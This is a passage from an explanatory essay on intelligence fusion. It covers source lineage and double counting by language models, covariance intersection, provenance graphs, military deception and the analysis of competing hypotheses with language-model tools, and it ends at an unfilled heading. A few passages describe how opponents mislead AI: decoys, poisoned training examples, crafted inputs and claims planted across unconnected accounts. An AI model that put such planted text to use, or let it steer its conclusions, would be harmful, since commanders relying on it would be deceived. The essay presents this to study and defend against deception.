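In their tests, the small model Qwen3-4B became 7.5 percentage points more confident in a claim when it saw one study by five routes instead of one. When the five routes led to five different studies, its confidence rose only another 0.4 points. Merging equivalent routes before the model saw them almost eliminated the increase from repetition, and the model still responded to separate studies. After the team trained the model to avoid repetition, it repeated itself less but also stopped sooner and missed evidence. Where six origins were available, it reached about a third of them, compared with more than four-fifths before training.

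Metales and colleagues tried the same idea on a simulated stream of news. When they showed each model only one report from every detected group of copies, the share of copied lies it accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points. The share of true claims accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

Counting each origin once can discard real evidence, though. Three looks by one radar share its calibration error but not its random noise, so the second and third looks still add something. Shao and colleagues measured this loss with two invented sources that each issued three reports, every report being right 65% of the time. If a source's three reports err independently, their agreement is worth three reports. It is worth 1.70 reports when the correlation between errors is 0.3, 1.27 when it is 0.6, and one when it is 1. Given these parameters in the prompt and no further help, Claude Opus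 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right when the errors were independent. Both did worse when told to count each source once, because they followed that instruction. Medicine offers a sensible precedent: reviewers following the Cochrane Handbook are supposed to link all reports of one trial but keep the useful information in each, according to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026).

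### Covariance intersection

Numerical estimates allow a more exact treatment. If engineers know the correlation between two estimates, they can include it in the calculation. In a network they often don't, because keeping track of it takes either a central computer or reliable links between all the nodes, as Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025), in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates*, point out. Covariance intersection combines the estimates without it:

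$$P_{CI}^{-1} = \omega P_A^{-1} + (1-\omega)P_B^{-1},$$

$$\hat x_{CI} = P_{CI}\left[\omega P_A^{-1}\hat x_A + (1-\omega)P_B^{-1}\hat x_B\right].$$

Here $\hat x_A$ and $\hat x_B$ are the two estimates, and the covariance matrices $P_A$ and $P_B$ describe how far off each estimate may be in each direction. The software picks the weight $\omega$, between 0 and 1, that makes the combined estimate most precise.

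Covariance intersection loses precision when the estimates really are independent. In an example from *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026), two estimates each have a variance of 1. The independence formula gives a combined variance of 0.5, and covariance intersection gives 1. For two radars that are each typically off by 100 metres, covariance intersection would keep the combined error at 100 metres instead of reducing it to 71. The benefit is that the two estimators that kept swapping copies would also stay at 100 metres, however many times they swapped.

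Combining sensors with different strengths loses less accuracy. Suppose one radar is typically off by 10 metres north–south and 100 metres east–west, and the other has the reverse pattern. Covariance intersection gives a combined error of about 14 metres in both directions, compared with 10 if the errors were known to be independent. Partial knowledge of how the errors are related also helps. *Optimality of Split Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2023) studies a version that separates the part of each error known to be independent from the part whose correlation is unknown. If each part accounts for half the variance, two radars with typical errors of 100 metres each yield a combined error of about 87 metres.

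Trumpf and colleagues prove that no other unbiased linear rule does better while guaranteeing that precision is never overstated, whatever the correlation. The guarantee fails if the radars' stated errors leave out a shared fault, such as a bad survey point. The combined estimate will then be less accurate than stated.

### Separate data pipelines

Discounting shared evidence prevents double counting, but it doesn't provide an independent check. An independent check requires a channel with its own data pipeline, including separate collection, cleaning, translation and retrieval. In the border case, a second team might count the vehicles from a different sensor, set its own detection threshold, have another linguist translate the officer's phone call, and search an index it built itself. It would then have a chance of finding that the forest holds 120 vehicles.

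One shared step can undo much of the benefit of independent channels. Two independent channels that are each right 80% of the time are both wrong on 4% of yes-or-no questions. If they use the same translation software, and its mistakes cause half of each channel's errors, they are both wrong on about 11%.

Running several AI agents doesn't by itself create several pipelines. In *CARA* (2026), a question-answering system, agents search the same knowledge graph in parallel, and the system ranks evidence higher if several of them find it. This makes the answer less dependent on one unlucky search. But if the graph contains an error, the agents can all find it, and the system then ranks the error higher. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents that share a document collection, upstream tool or generated summary may supply much less information than the number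 of their messages suggests.

A second pipeline is expensive because somebody has to build and staff every stage twice. It also doesn't replace the provenance graph, since both pipelines can still draw on the same original source.

### Removing a source

Provenance graphs also make it possible to test how much a conclusion depends on one source. *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (Friedman, Rye et al., 2020) describes a prototype for this, funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory. For every conclusion, the software finds each set of sources and processing steps that is enough to support it, called an "environment". When a user switches off a source or step, the conclusion survives if at least one of its environments doesn't include that source or step.

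In their fictional example, three lines of evidence support the claim that a cargo ship, the *Lady Ada*, was once in the United States: the ship's own position signal, a shipping news service and a Twitter post. If the user switches off everything the ship reported about itself, the other two lines remain. If the user also switches off the software that picks out names in text, the claim has no support left, because the news report and the post both went through that software. A list of sources would not have revealed this dependence. *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020) describes a companion prototype that applies the method to plans. In its example, every action that involves taking a picture depends on one belief about what is visible from a single waypoint.

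This kind of software could also have helped with the fabricator whose report nobody withdrew. An analyst could have disabled him as a source once, and the software would have flagged every assessment that used him.

The test is harder to interpret when a language model draws the conclusion. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes software that infers private facts about people from their files and cites the files it used. Researchers deleted all the cited files for 30 people it had been right about, then ran it again. It still succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 88% after they deleted the same number of files at random. The cited files therefore mattered, but most of the inferences didn't need them. A conclusion that survives may have good support elsewhere, or the model may have relied on something it never cited.

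### Lost, hidden and disguised origins

All of this requires a record of where each report came from. Friedman and colleagues assume that every program logs its sources completely and correctly, and they warn that the results are otherwise unusable or even misleading. They had not yet tested the prototype with users. Ordinary summarising can lose information about sourcing. Jiao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when asked directly, correctly judged 97 of 100 weakly sourced claims. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching GPT-4o's label to the summary cut that to 3, so a system should pass on such judgments in a separate field rather than rely on the summary text to convey them.

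Agencies also hide where reports come from on purpose. In the Iraq case, CIA reports described sources in ways that protected them, so analysts often couldn't tell whether a series of reports came from one person or several. The New York Times (2004) reported that an internal CIA review found single sources described in more than one way, which made it easier for an analyst to believe there was a second source. A permanent code number for each source would let software count sources without using their names. But it would also let anyone with access to the database collect everything an agent had reported, which might be enough to identify the agent.

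Without a record, software has to infer copying from the text, and the usual method, comparing short runs of words, misses paraphrases. When Metales and colleagues used a standard detector of this kind, it caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded. Even a 92% detection rate is too low if the software simply counts sources. With ten copies of a lie, the chance of missing at least one is $1 - 0.92^{10}$, or 57%, and the missed copy looks like a second source.

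Their alternative ignores wording and measures what share of the names, numbers, dates and quotations in a later report are new. If fewer than 40% are new, the software treats the report as a copy. This caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4 and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it recognised 17% of the articles in which journalists had reworked the same agency story or press release, because journalists usually add details. An intelligence officer who adds context to an ally's report does much the same. And if an opponent feeds the same false story to two agents who have never met, even a complete provenance graph will show two origins instead of one.

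## Cross-checking sources against deception

Provenance tracing can find reports that copied one another. It can't expose an opponent who feeds the same story to unconnected sources.

A headquarters that fuses everything in a single pipeline is easier to deceive. Suppose the neighbouring army in the border case learns that the system depends heavily on radar counts of vehicles and gives little weight to medical supplies. It can then drive empty lorries along the forest road every night to simulate an attack, or prepare a real one in ways the system discounts. Everyone who relies on the pipeline makes the same mistake. If a second pipeline weighs different evidence, the opponent has to find out about both and fool both at once.

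Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue in *Military Deception* that more capable AI doesn't remove this weakness. Every method of fusion rests on assumptions, and wrong assumptions lead to wrong conclusions however capable the system is. Combining data from many sensors on many targets also requires approximations, such as the pruning that trackers do, and these sometimes give wrong answers that an opponent could learn to provoke. The argument is theoretical, and they don't test it.

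### Hiding the real and showing the false

The American scholar Barton Whaley divided deception into hiding what is real and showing what is false. An army can hide a force by masking it against its background, repackaging it as something else, or dazzling the observer with confusing signals. It can show a false force by mimicking a familiar one, inventing a new one, or setting up decoys.

Whaley's theory of detection starts from the fact that a fake never matches the original in every respect. A real armoured brigade has fuel deliveries and sick soldiers as well as tanks, and it leaves ruts in the mud. Inflatable tanks have the right outline but leave no ruts. Whaley calls these mismatches incongruities. They occur on both sides of a deception, since the false force lacks something a real one would have, and something is odd about the place where the real force is hiding.

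Fusion software can delete clues to deception, because much of it removes whatever doesn't fit. A tracker's gate rejects returns far from the predicted path, and a summariser may drop the one report that contradicts the others. Removing such data is sensible when it is random noise, but a deceiver's mistakes look like noise too.

People also mishandle anomalies. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004), a study from the US research organisation MITRE, lists four common errors. Analysts overlook anomalies, or blame them on gaps in collection. If they take an anomaly seriously, they may not connect it with deception. If they suspect deception, they often fail to ask what the opponent would gain by it and to test that idea against all the evidence.

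Some of the remedies come from R. V. Jones, a physicist in British scientific intelligence during the Second World War. He advised examining an anomaly with several kinds of collection and at different resolutions, and comparing both the average and the spread of the data with those of normal data. If the radar in the border case counted exactly forty vehicles at the same spacing on all three nights, the average might be unremarkable, but the lack of variation would be suspicious because real columns have breakdowns.

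Jones also recommended experiments that force an enemy to reveal something. American codebreakers ran one in May 1942, when they suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway Island. They had the garrison report in an unencrypted radio message that it was short of fresh water. A Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of water.

### Three kinds of source, one opponent

Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies could not hide their nearly two million troops in southern England, but they could mislead Germany about where those troops would land. According to the Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day*, German planners already thought Calais was the most likely landing site because the crossing was short and within easy reach of air cover. An operation called Fortitude South gave them more reasons to think so. Real and fictitious units exchanged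 radio messages, and crews built fake headquarters and equipment for German aircraft to see. General George Patton took command of an army group that didn't exist, and double agents supplied matching details.

Germany had intercepts, aerial reconnaissance and agents' reports that supported one another, but the Allies were behind all three. The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies* quotes John Masterman, who chaired the committee in charge of the double agents, as saying "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". Decrypted German messages had shown the British that no other German agents were at work in Britain. The double agent Garbo attributed his reports to sub-agents he had made up, so a German provenance graph would have shown several human sources instead of one. After the Normandy landings, German commanders kept reserves near Calais to meet a second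 invasion that never came.

A deceiver has good reason to take over as many channels as possible. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, explains that people trust a small body of consistent evidence more than a larger body with some contradictions. But the deceiver doesn't need to control every channel, because people explain away whatever contradicts a story they already believe. Britain once tried to expose one of its own double agents to make the others look more trustworthy, and the Germans refused to believe he was disloyal to them.

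Heuer also reports figures from Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone tried it, and in 79% of the cases it exploited what the victim already believed. Some warning was available in every case. The success rate may overstate how often deception works in general, since historians probably give failed deceptions less attention than successful ones.

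### Attack or feint in the north

An analyst can allow for deception by treating it as a separate hypothesis, with its own probability and predictions. Suppose the neighbouring army in the border case does intend to attack, and the headquarters must decide whether the build-up in the north is the main effort or a feint to draw defenders away from the south. "Attack in the north" has an initial probability of 0.6 and "feint in the north" 0.4.

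Satellite images then show tanks in the north, and intercepted messages mention a northern offensive. The opponent controls what appears in both, and would arrange the same tanks and messages for a feint as for an attack. A third source is outside the opponent's control, such as a view of a distant ammunition depot that the opponent doesn't know anyone is watching. This source would show northern preparations with probability 0.7 if the attack is real and 0.2 if it is a feint.

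| Evidence | Probability if attack | Probability if feint | Probability of attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | – | – | 0.60 |
| Images of tanks | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Intercepted messages | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Outside source reports preparations | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| Or: outside source reports none | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

The calculation for a positive report is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{report}) = \frac{0.6\times 0.7}{0.6\times 0.7+0.4\times 0.2} = 0.84.$$

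The images and the intercepts don't favor either hypothesis because each is equally likely under both. Twenty more images of the same tanks wouldn't help. The strength of corroboration therefore depends on what the opponent can control, and the number of sources is a poor guide to that strength.

Leaving deception out of the calculation can keep an estimate wrong even after contrary evidence arrives. If the headquarters takes the images and intercepts at face value and treats each as four times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not, the estimated probability of an attack rises from 0.6 to 0.96. Silence from the outside source then lowers the estimate only to 0.90, when it should be 0.36.

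Nobody can be sure that a source is outside the opponent's control. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the opponent also controls this source and would make it behave during a feint just as it would before an attack. Its chance of reporting preparations during a feint then rises from 0.2 to 0.45. The source is still useful, but much less so, because a positive report now moves the estimate only to 0.70, and silence moves it to 0.45.

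An opponent's control over evidence also depends on how hard the evidence is to fake. Tents and radio messages are easy to fake, but moving weeks' worth of artillery ammunition takes nearly as much effort for a feint as for an attack, and it diverts the ammunition from the real attack. Such evidence remains informative even if the opponent knows that someone is watching.

### MITRE's counter-deception method

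Stech and Elsässer built software around this kind of reasoning, starting from analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), Heuer's procedure for comparing every item of evidence with every hypothesis. They worried that ACH could make analysts easier to deceive, because it has them judge how likely a hypothesis is given the evidence but doesn't direct their attention to the false-positive rate, which is how often the same evidence would appear if the hypothesis were false.

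Their example is a country where someone detects krypton gas, which they treat as a by-product of uranium enrichment, although it is better known as a sign of reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. Suppose enrichment has a prior probability of 10% and would produce detectable krypton 90% of the time. If krypton would otherwise turn up 5% of the time, detecting it raises the probability of enrichment to 67%. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks. If a country has so many pipelines that krypton would turn up 50% of the time without enrichment, detecting it raises the probability to only 17%. A government that wanted to frighten its neighbours could also release the gas on purpose.

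For each possible observation $E$ and hypothesis $H$, one of their programs computes the ratio

$$\frac{p(E\mid H)}{p(E\mid \text{not } H)}.$$

An observation with a ratio near 1 is uninformative. Observations with ratios far from 1 are those a deceiver would have to hide or might want to simulate, so the next collection effort should focus on them. They often include informative absences, which people tend to overlook. For military situations, the program generates the opponent's possible courses of action. For broader strategic questions, analysts supply the hypotheses and probabilities, which is the slowest step, and the program adds a hypothesis called "Other".

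The method also separates local deception from global deception, which is part of a coordinated plan. A greedy agent who invents a story is a local problem, as is fog that hides a road, while a double agent or a smokescreen is global. A single report may look the same in either case, but a coordinated plan produces errors that match across dates, events and sensors, which local problems rarely do. Two channels whose errors were independent in peacetime may therefore fail together against a deceiver.

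Stech and Elsässer applied the method to the Battle of Midway, where American carriers ambushed and sank four Japanese carriers in June 1942. The US Navy had used false radio traffic to suggest that its carriers were still in the South Pacific. Japanese intelligence heard much of this traffic, but nobody had sighted a carrier there since 17 May, and the carriers had no apparent reason to be there. The analysis started with a 70% probability that Midway's defenders would be surprised and send their carriers later, and a 9% probability of an ambush. The signs of deception alone raised the probability of an ambush to over 85%, and all the evidence together raised it to 98%.

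These figures are weak evidence that the method works, because the people who assigned the probabilities knew how the battle had ended. When the same study simply counted the evidence for and against each hypothesis, an ambush came out about as likely as the outcome Japan expected. So most of the certainty came from the numbers the researchers attached to the evidence. Their historical finding is more persuasive. Japanese planners had raised the possibility of an ambush in their own exercises, but they considered the hypotheses one at a time and never compared all of them with all the evidence.

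### Decoys, poisoned data and planted text

Armed forces now plan deceptions to fool AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a Chinese doctrine of "counter-AI warfare" with three targets. An opponent can corrupt the data with decoys, false signatures or poisoned examples (misleading items slipped into a model's training data), confuse the algorithm with carefully made inputs, and tie up computing power by flooding sensors with noise. The loss of computing power threatens rival hypotheses in particular, because a tracker that runs short of it has to delete hypotheses sooner.

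In one Chinese exercise, the Blue force fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting had identified as artillery. Many of the targets were decoys, and firing at them revealed Blue's own positions. Blue had lost more than half its fire units by the time the controllers stopped the exercise. This explanation for Blue's defeat comes from the winning commander, and Defense One gives no figures for how often the decoys fooled each type of sensor, so the report doesn't establish whether a cross-check between sensors would have prevented the defeat.

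A second type of sensor helps in principle because a decoy then has to fool both. Suppose a camera accepts 30% of decoys as real and a heat sensor accepts 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both accept the same decoy 6% of the time. This 6% is their co-failure rate on decoys, the share of cases in which every sensor is wrong at once. But if the opponent makes sure that every decoy warm enough to fool the heat sensor also looks right to the camera, the rate is 20%, and the camera adds no protection.

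Opponents have the means to try deceiving several kinds of sensor at once. Defense One lists Chinese companies that sell inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, and camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors together. Chinese military writers also discuss imitating a vehicle's engine vibration. The same deception may therefore fool two sensors pointed at one object. Watching a different part of the operation, such as the fuel supply, forces the opponent to fake that too.

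Requiring both sensors to agree also makes the system dismiss more real vehicles. If each sensor recognises 90% of them and their errors are independent, both recognise only 81%, so the share dismissed rises from 10% to 19%. Software could avoid this by reporting the disagreement as "vehicle or decoy", which keeps both hypotheses open for someone to check.

*Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) considers it conceivable that an opponent will soon insert synthetic satellite images into another country's image supply, without needing a physical decoy. A secure record of each image's origin would help catch these, but not a genuine photograph of an inflatable tank. Geist and Blumenthal point out that software that looks for statistical traces of fakery needs genuine examples for comparison, and that an opponent could spoil these by adding artificial-looking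 flaws to its real radio traffic. They also expect some deception to aim at confusion instead of a particular false belief. Keeping several hypotheses open is less helpful in that case, because the evidence never favours any of them.

Planting text takes even less effort. The web pages that misled GPT-4o-mini in tests by Jiao and colleagues had a common origin that a model could find. But if an opponent posts the same claim through five accounts with no visible connection, the model loses that clue, and the headquarters needs evidence from somewhere the opponent can't post.

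Training can prepare people for some deception. A Chinese drone regiment added a mix of real and fake targets to its drills in 2023, and Defense One recommends that major US exercises do the same. Chinese military writers also want war games that record when officers overrule a mistaken algorithm and why. These records would be more useful if they also included how often officers overruled an algorithm that was right.

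### What suspicion costs

Looking for deception can lead people to reject the truth. Whaley found ten cases in which the victim of an attack had obtained the attacker's detailed plans beforehand. The victims believed all five sets of plans that were fake and dismissed as fakes four of the five that were genuine. They were right in only one case of ten, and random guessing would probably have been more accurate. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, however, and victims who judged correctly may be less likely to appear in a study of surprise.

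If deception is rare, even a fairly good detector can flag more honest reports than planted ones. Suppose an opponent planted 10 of every 100 reports, and a detector flags 80% of the planted reports and 20% of the honest ones. It would flag 8 planted reports and 18 honest ones, so a headquarters that discarded everything flagged would lose more than twice as many honest reports as planted ones.

In one of Heuer's examples, Israeli military intelligence judged in November 1977 that the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was most likely cover for an attack. Sadat came, and the two countries later signed a peace treaty. In the other, the CIA spent years trying to decide whether the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko was genuine. Heuer writes that once someone assumes deception, they can make almost any evidence fit, taking contradictions as a sign that the story is false and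 consistency as a sign that it was rehearsed. The feint hypothesis in the worked example is easier to test because its probability of northern preparations is set in advance at only 0.2, so a report of them counts against it.

General warnings to be alert may even make matters worse. Heuer argues that a suspicious analyst tends to dismiss information that doesn't fit existing beliefs, which is what a deceiver exploiting those beliefs wants. Language models can also overreact, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did to the note about a shared wire story.

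An opponent can also encourage suspicion. Stech and Elsässer describe a tactic called the double play, in which the deceiver reveals the true plan in a way that looks suspicious, so that analysts reject it. The Modern War Institute essay advises American planners to break an enemy's trust in its AI tools by overwhelming them with false signals. If a headquarters stops using a reliable AI tool after a few planted errors, the opponent has achieved much of its aim.

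Heuer suggests a counter-deception staff for questions too large for one analyst, so that someone has time to build the case for deception properly. He warns against letting it become an elite or a permanent devil's advocate. He also observes that people tend to make a yes-or-no decision about a doubtful source and then ignore the reports they reject. A headquarters can instead give such a report less weight. In the feint example, a positive report from a source with an even chance of being under enemy control still raises the probability of attack from 0.60 to 0.70.

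## Automating the analysis of competing hypotheses

It is easier to keep a doubtful report in play if an analyst has somewhere to record what it implies for each hypothesis. Richards Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the procedure that Stech and Elsässer built on, uses a table for this. US and British government handbooks both teach it. Heuer's own chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". It has eight steps:

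1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including things that should have happened and didn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and judge how well it fits each hypothesis.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and delete evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
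5. Draw tentative conclusions by trying to disprove each hypothesis.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
8. Name future observations that would show events taking a different course.

The seventh of the eight steps would show a commander the rejected alternatives. A language model can now carry out all eight, so it matters whether the procedure works for people and what changes when a model fills in the table.

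### A matrix for the border case

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes the usual scoring, in which ratings run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). Only the negative ratings count towards the total, and the hypothesis with the least inconsistency ranks first. The table below applies this scoring to the border case. The numbers in brackets are invented probabilities of seeing each item if the hypothesis were true, which Bayes' rule requires and ACH doesn't use.

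| Evidence | Exercise | Bluff | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns drive into the forest | +1 (0.9) | +1 (0.9) | +1 (0.9) |
| Tents and a field kitchen | +1 (0.9) | +1 (0.9) | +1 (0.9) |
| Government announces its annual exercise | +1 (0.9) | +1 (0.9) | +1 (0.9) |
| Officer thinks he'll probably be home in two weeks | +1 (0.8) | +1 (0.8) | −1 (0.3) |
| Agent reports blood supplies sent forward | −2 (0.1) | −1 (0.2) | +1 (0.5) |
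| Inconsistency score | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The first three rows don't help an analyst choose between the hypotheses. An analyst who suspects an exercise could easily count the vehicles, the tents and the announcement as three confirmations, but a government planning an attack would also need tents and would probably announce an exercise as cover. The best argument for the matrix is that filling in the whole row makes this obvious.

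ACH ranks the exercise last. Bayes' rule can disagree, because it multiplies the probabilities in each column by a starting probability:

$$P(H_i \mid e_1,\dots,e_n) \propto P(H_i)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(e_j \mid H_i).$$

Suppose that earlier build-ups on this border suggest starting probabilities of 75% for an exercise, 15% for a bluff and 10% for an attack. The first three rows cancel out. The exercise scores 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.060, the bluff 0.024 and the attack 0.015, which normalize to about 61%, 24% and 15%. The exercise is therefore the most probable hypothesis, even though ACH ranks it last.

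Most of the disagreement comes from the starting probabilities, which ACH doesn't use. If all three hypotheses start equally likely, Bayes' rule gives 21%, 41% and 38%, which is close to the ACH ranking. ACH is therefore most misleading when one explanation is much more common than the others, as exercises are.

The scoring also leaves out supporting evidence. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, one hypothesis has four ratings of +2 and one of −2, while another has ratings of 0, 0, +1, 0 and −1. The second wins because it has less evidence against it, although almost no evidence supports it. The researchers suspect that the rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of falsification, in which a single black swan disproves "all swans are white". Few single reports could disprove a hypothesis such as "this force is here for an exercise".

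The sixth step shows how much the result depends on the agent. Without the blood report, the exercise and the bluff tie at 0 and the attack comes last, while the probability of an attack by Bayes' rule falls from 15% to 4%. If copies of the blood report fill three rows, the attack leads clearly in ACH and its probability by Bayes' rule reaches about 71%. Analysts therefore need to trace copies before they fill in the matrix.

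### What happened when analysts used it

Few studies have tested ACH, and most are small. Dhami, Belton and Mandel describe the early ones in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019). In 2008 Lehner and colleagues gave 24 people evidence in stages and measured confirmation bias, here the tendency to see later evidence as supporting their initial belief. ACH reduced this bias in people with no analytic experience but not in experienced people, who were less biased to begin with. It didn't seem to make people more willing to change their minds.

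In another 2008 study, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH, and confirmation bias was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. Because every group used ACH, the study can't show whether the method helped, but it suggests that the results depend on who fills in the matrix. Martha Whitesmith's 2019 experiment found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived.

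The most informative test involved 50 British intelligence analysts. Half of them, chosen at random, had a half-day course in ACH and then used it on an invented problem, while the others used whatever approach they liked. The analysts had to work out which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and had 12 items of evidence, such as the man's language, with the percentage of each tribe that each item fitted. Bayes' rule gave the Conda tribe 46%, and the largest tribe, the Dengo, 31%. Dhami and colleagues then went through the analysts' written work:

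| What analysts did | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well items separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion consistent with their own analysis | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
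| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

ACH made the analysts more thorough, but they got no more answers right. It also seems to have led them to neglect the population shares, as one would expect when the matrix has no row for them. Few of the trained analysts followed the method exactly. Only five counted just the inconsistent evidence, while 19 also counted supporting evidence.

Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities that the same 50 people gave in a questionnaire afterwards, so the two papers amount to one experiment. The ACH group was better at judging which evidence was useful, but the control group's probabilities were slightly more accurate and came closer to adding up properly. Simple arithmetic helped far more than ACH. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities as little as possible to make them add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which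 reduced the average error by 61%.

Defenders of ACH can fairly reply that the tribe problem does not test most of what the method is for. The analysts received the complete list of hypotheses, so nobody had to think of an explanation that others had missed. They also received exact probabilities and evidence that they knew to be true. All 25 people in the control group considered all four tribes without training. Heuer also recommends ACH for controversial questions where analysts want an audit trail of what they considered, and he warns them not to let the matrix dictate the conclusion. On this view, the main product of ACH is a record that a colleague can challenge cell by cell, and accuracy on a puzzle is a poor measure of how useful that record is.

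Another reply is that participants in the experiments applied ACH badly. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman and colleagues (2021) concluded that participants had failed to apply the method properly to criminal evidence. There was also little bias to correct, since participants favoured questions that might clear the suspect whether or not they used ACH. But if trained professionals can't follow a procedure after a half-day course, that counts against the procedure as agencies use it. Mandel and colleagues reject a 2017 review by Stephen Coulthart that found the evidence for ACH "highly credible". The audit trail is a benefit, but the claim that ACH improves judgment has little support.

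### From calculators to language models

The first programs left the judgment to people. In the 2000s Heuer worked with the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) on free ACH software. An analyst enters the hypotheses and evidence, rates how consistent each item of evidence is with each hypothesis, and rates each item's credibility and relevance. The program adds up the weighted inconsistencies for each hypothesis and sorts the evidence by how well it separates the hypotheses. To check sensitivity, the analyst changes a rating and sees the new totals.

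In 2005 Simon Pope and Audun Jøsang proposed a version that replaces the totals with subjective logic, a form of probability that keeps ignorance separate from doubt. An opinion about a hypothesis has a belief $b$, a disbelief $d$ and an uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1, and a base rate $a$. The resulting probability is

$$E = b + a\,u.$$

A hypothesis with strong evidence on both sides might have $b = d = 0.5$ and $u = 0$. One with no evidence has $u = 1$ and, with a base rate of 0.5, the same probability of 0.5. A commander would want to know which case applies, because further collection is more likely to help in the second. The analyst still supplies the hypotheses and the evidence, and has to judge how likely each item is both if a hypothesis is true and if it is false. The method fixes ACH's neglect of base rates and false positives, but it requires the analyst to guess many more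 numbers.

CISpaces, a prototype from a joint US and British defence research programme, works with arguments instead of scores. Analysts draw a map of claims and mark which ones support or contradict each other. The software prompts them with standard critical questions, such as whether a witness was in a position to know. It then computes which sets of claims can stand together, given the objections to each. Each set is a candidate hypothesis, and the analyst may get several. The software recalculates the hypotheses when a claim changes, but people write the claims and judge how they are connected.

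Language models made it possible to automate the reading. In *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024) gave models a memory called a dynamic evidence tree. For each new report, the software searches for related earlier ones, has the model discard poor matches, and merges the rest into a thread with a short narrative, which serves as a hypothesis. It built 17 hypotheses from 111 reports in one training exercise. It separated relevant reports from irrelevant ones better than ordinary clustering did, but the reasoning stayed superficial. On the two larger plots, its F1 score (a combined measure of missed items and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) was 0.78 to 0.81, against 0.65 to 0.72 for clustering.

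Those models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are out of date, and current ones would probably do much better. But a better model wouldn't fix a flaw in the design. The software lists the hypotheses and finds the evidence, but it has no matrix for scoring hypotheses against each other and no sensitivity check. Instead, it takes the largest chain of events as its main answer. In the border case, a government announcement, a dozen articles and a field kitchen point to an exercise, while only one report about blood points to an attack, so the software would choose the exercise, which is the cover story.

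### Sharing the matrix with a model

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between analyst and model more carefully. In the comparison it demonstrates, the analyst writes the rival claims. The model searches a set of documents for relevant passages, rates whether each supports or attacks each claim, and fills in an ACH-style matrix with the most diagnostic rows at the top. The analyst can open the source of any row, overrule the model's rating, or exclude the row to see how that affects the conclusion. The model can suggest additions to the argument, but they take effect only if the analyst accepts them.

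In the intelligence example, an analyst uses five public assessments to judge whether the United States can close its supply gap in rare-earth magnets within five years. Most of the evidence in the matrix fits both "can" and "cannot". Dependence on China, for instance, is a reason to worry but doesn't show how fast new factories could open. The analyst therefore reports that the documents don't settle the question and lists milestones to watch. An ordinary summary of the same documents might well have given a confident forecast.

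In a legal example of the sensitivity check, a lawyer sets aside one inspector general's report, and a claim loses half its support. Friedman and colleagues' provenance software does something similar when a user switches off a source.

There is little evidence that GroundWork helps. Four professionals, from consulting, product development, law and immunology, watched a guided demonstration and commented. None was an intelligence analyst, and the study didn't measure whether anyone's conclusions improved. Their comments do reveal a problem with any matrix of this kind. Marking whether an item supports a claim doesn't show how much weight it deserves. The lawyer, for example, gives a Supreme Court ruling more weight than several lower-court rulings. Vink and colleagues also acknowledge that the system needs to get better at helping people notice missing evidence.

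One participant objected that sorting through documents is "my way of learning to understand those documents". The objection applies to automated ACH in general. If ACH's defenders are right that its benefit comes from making an analyst think about every cell, a model that fills in the cells may remove that benefit even if it still produces the audit trail.

### Models that use the techniques alone

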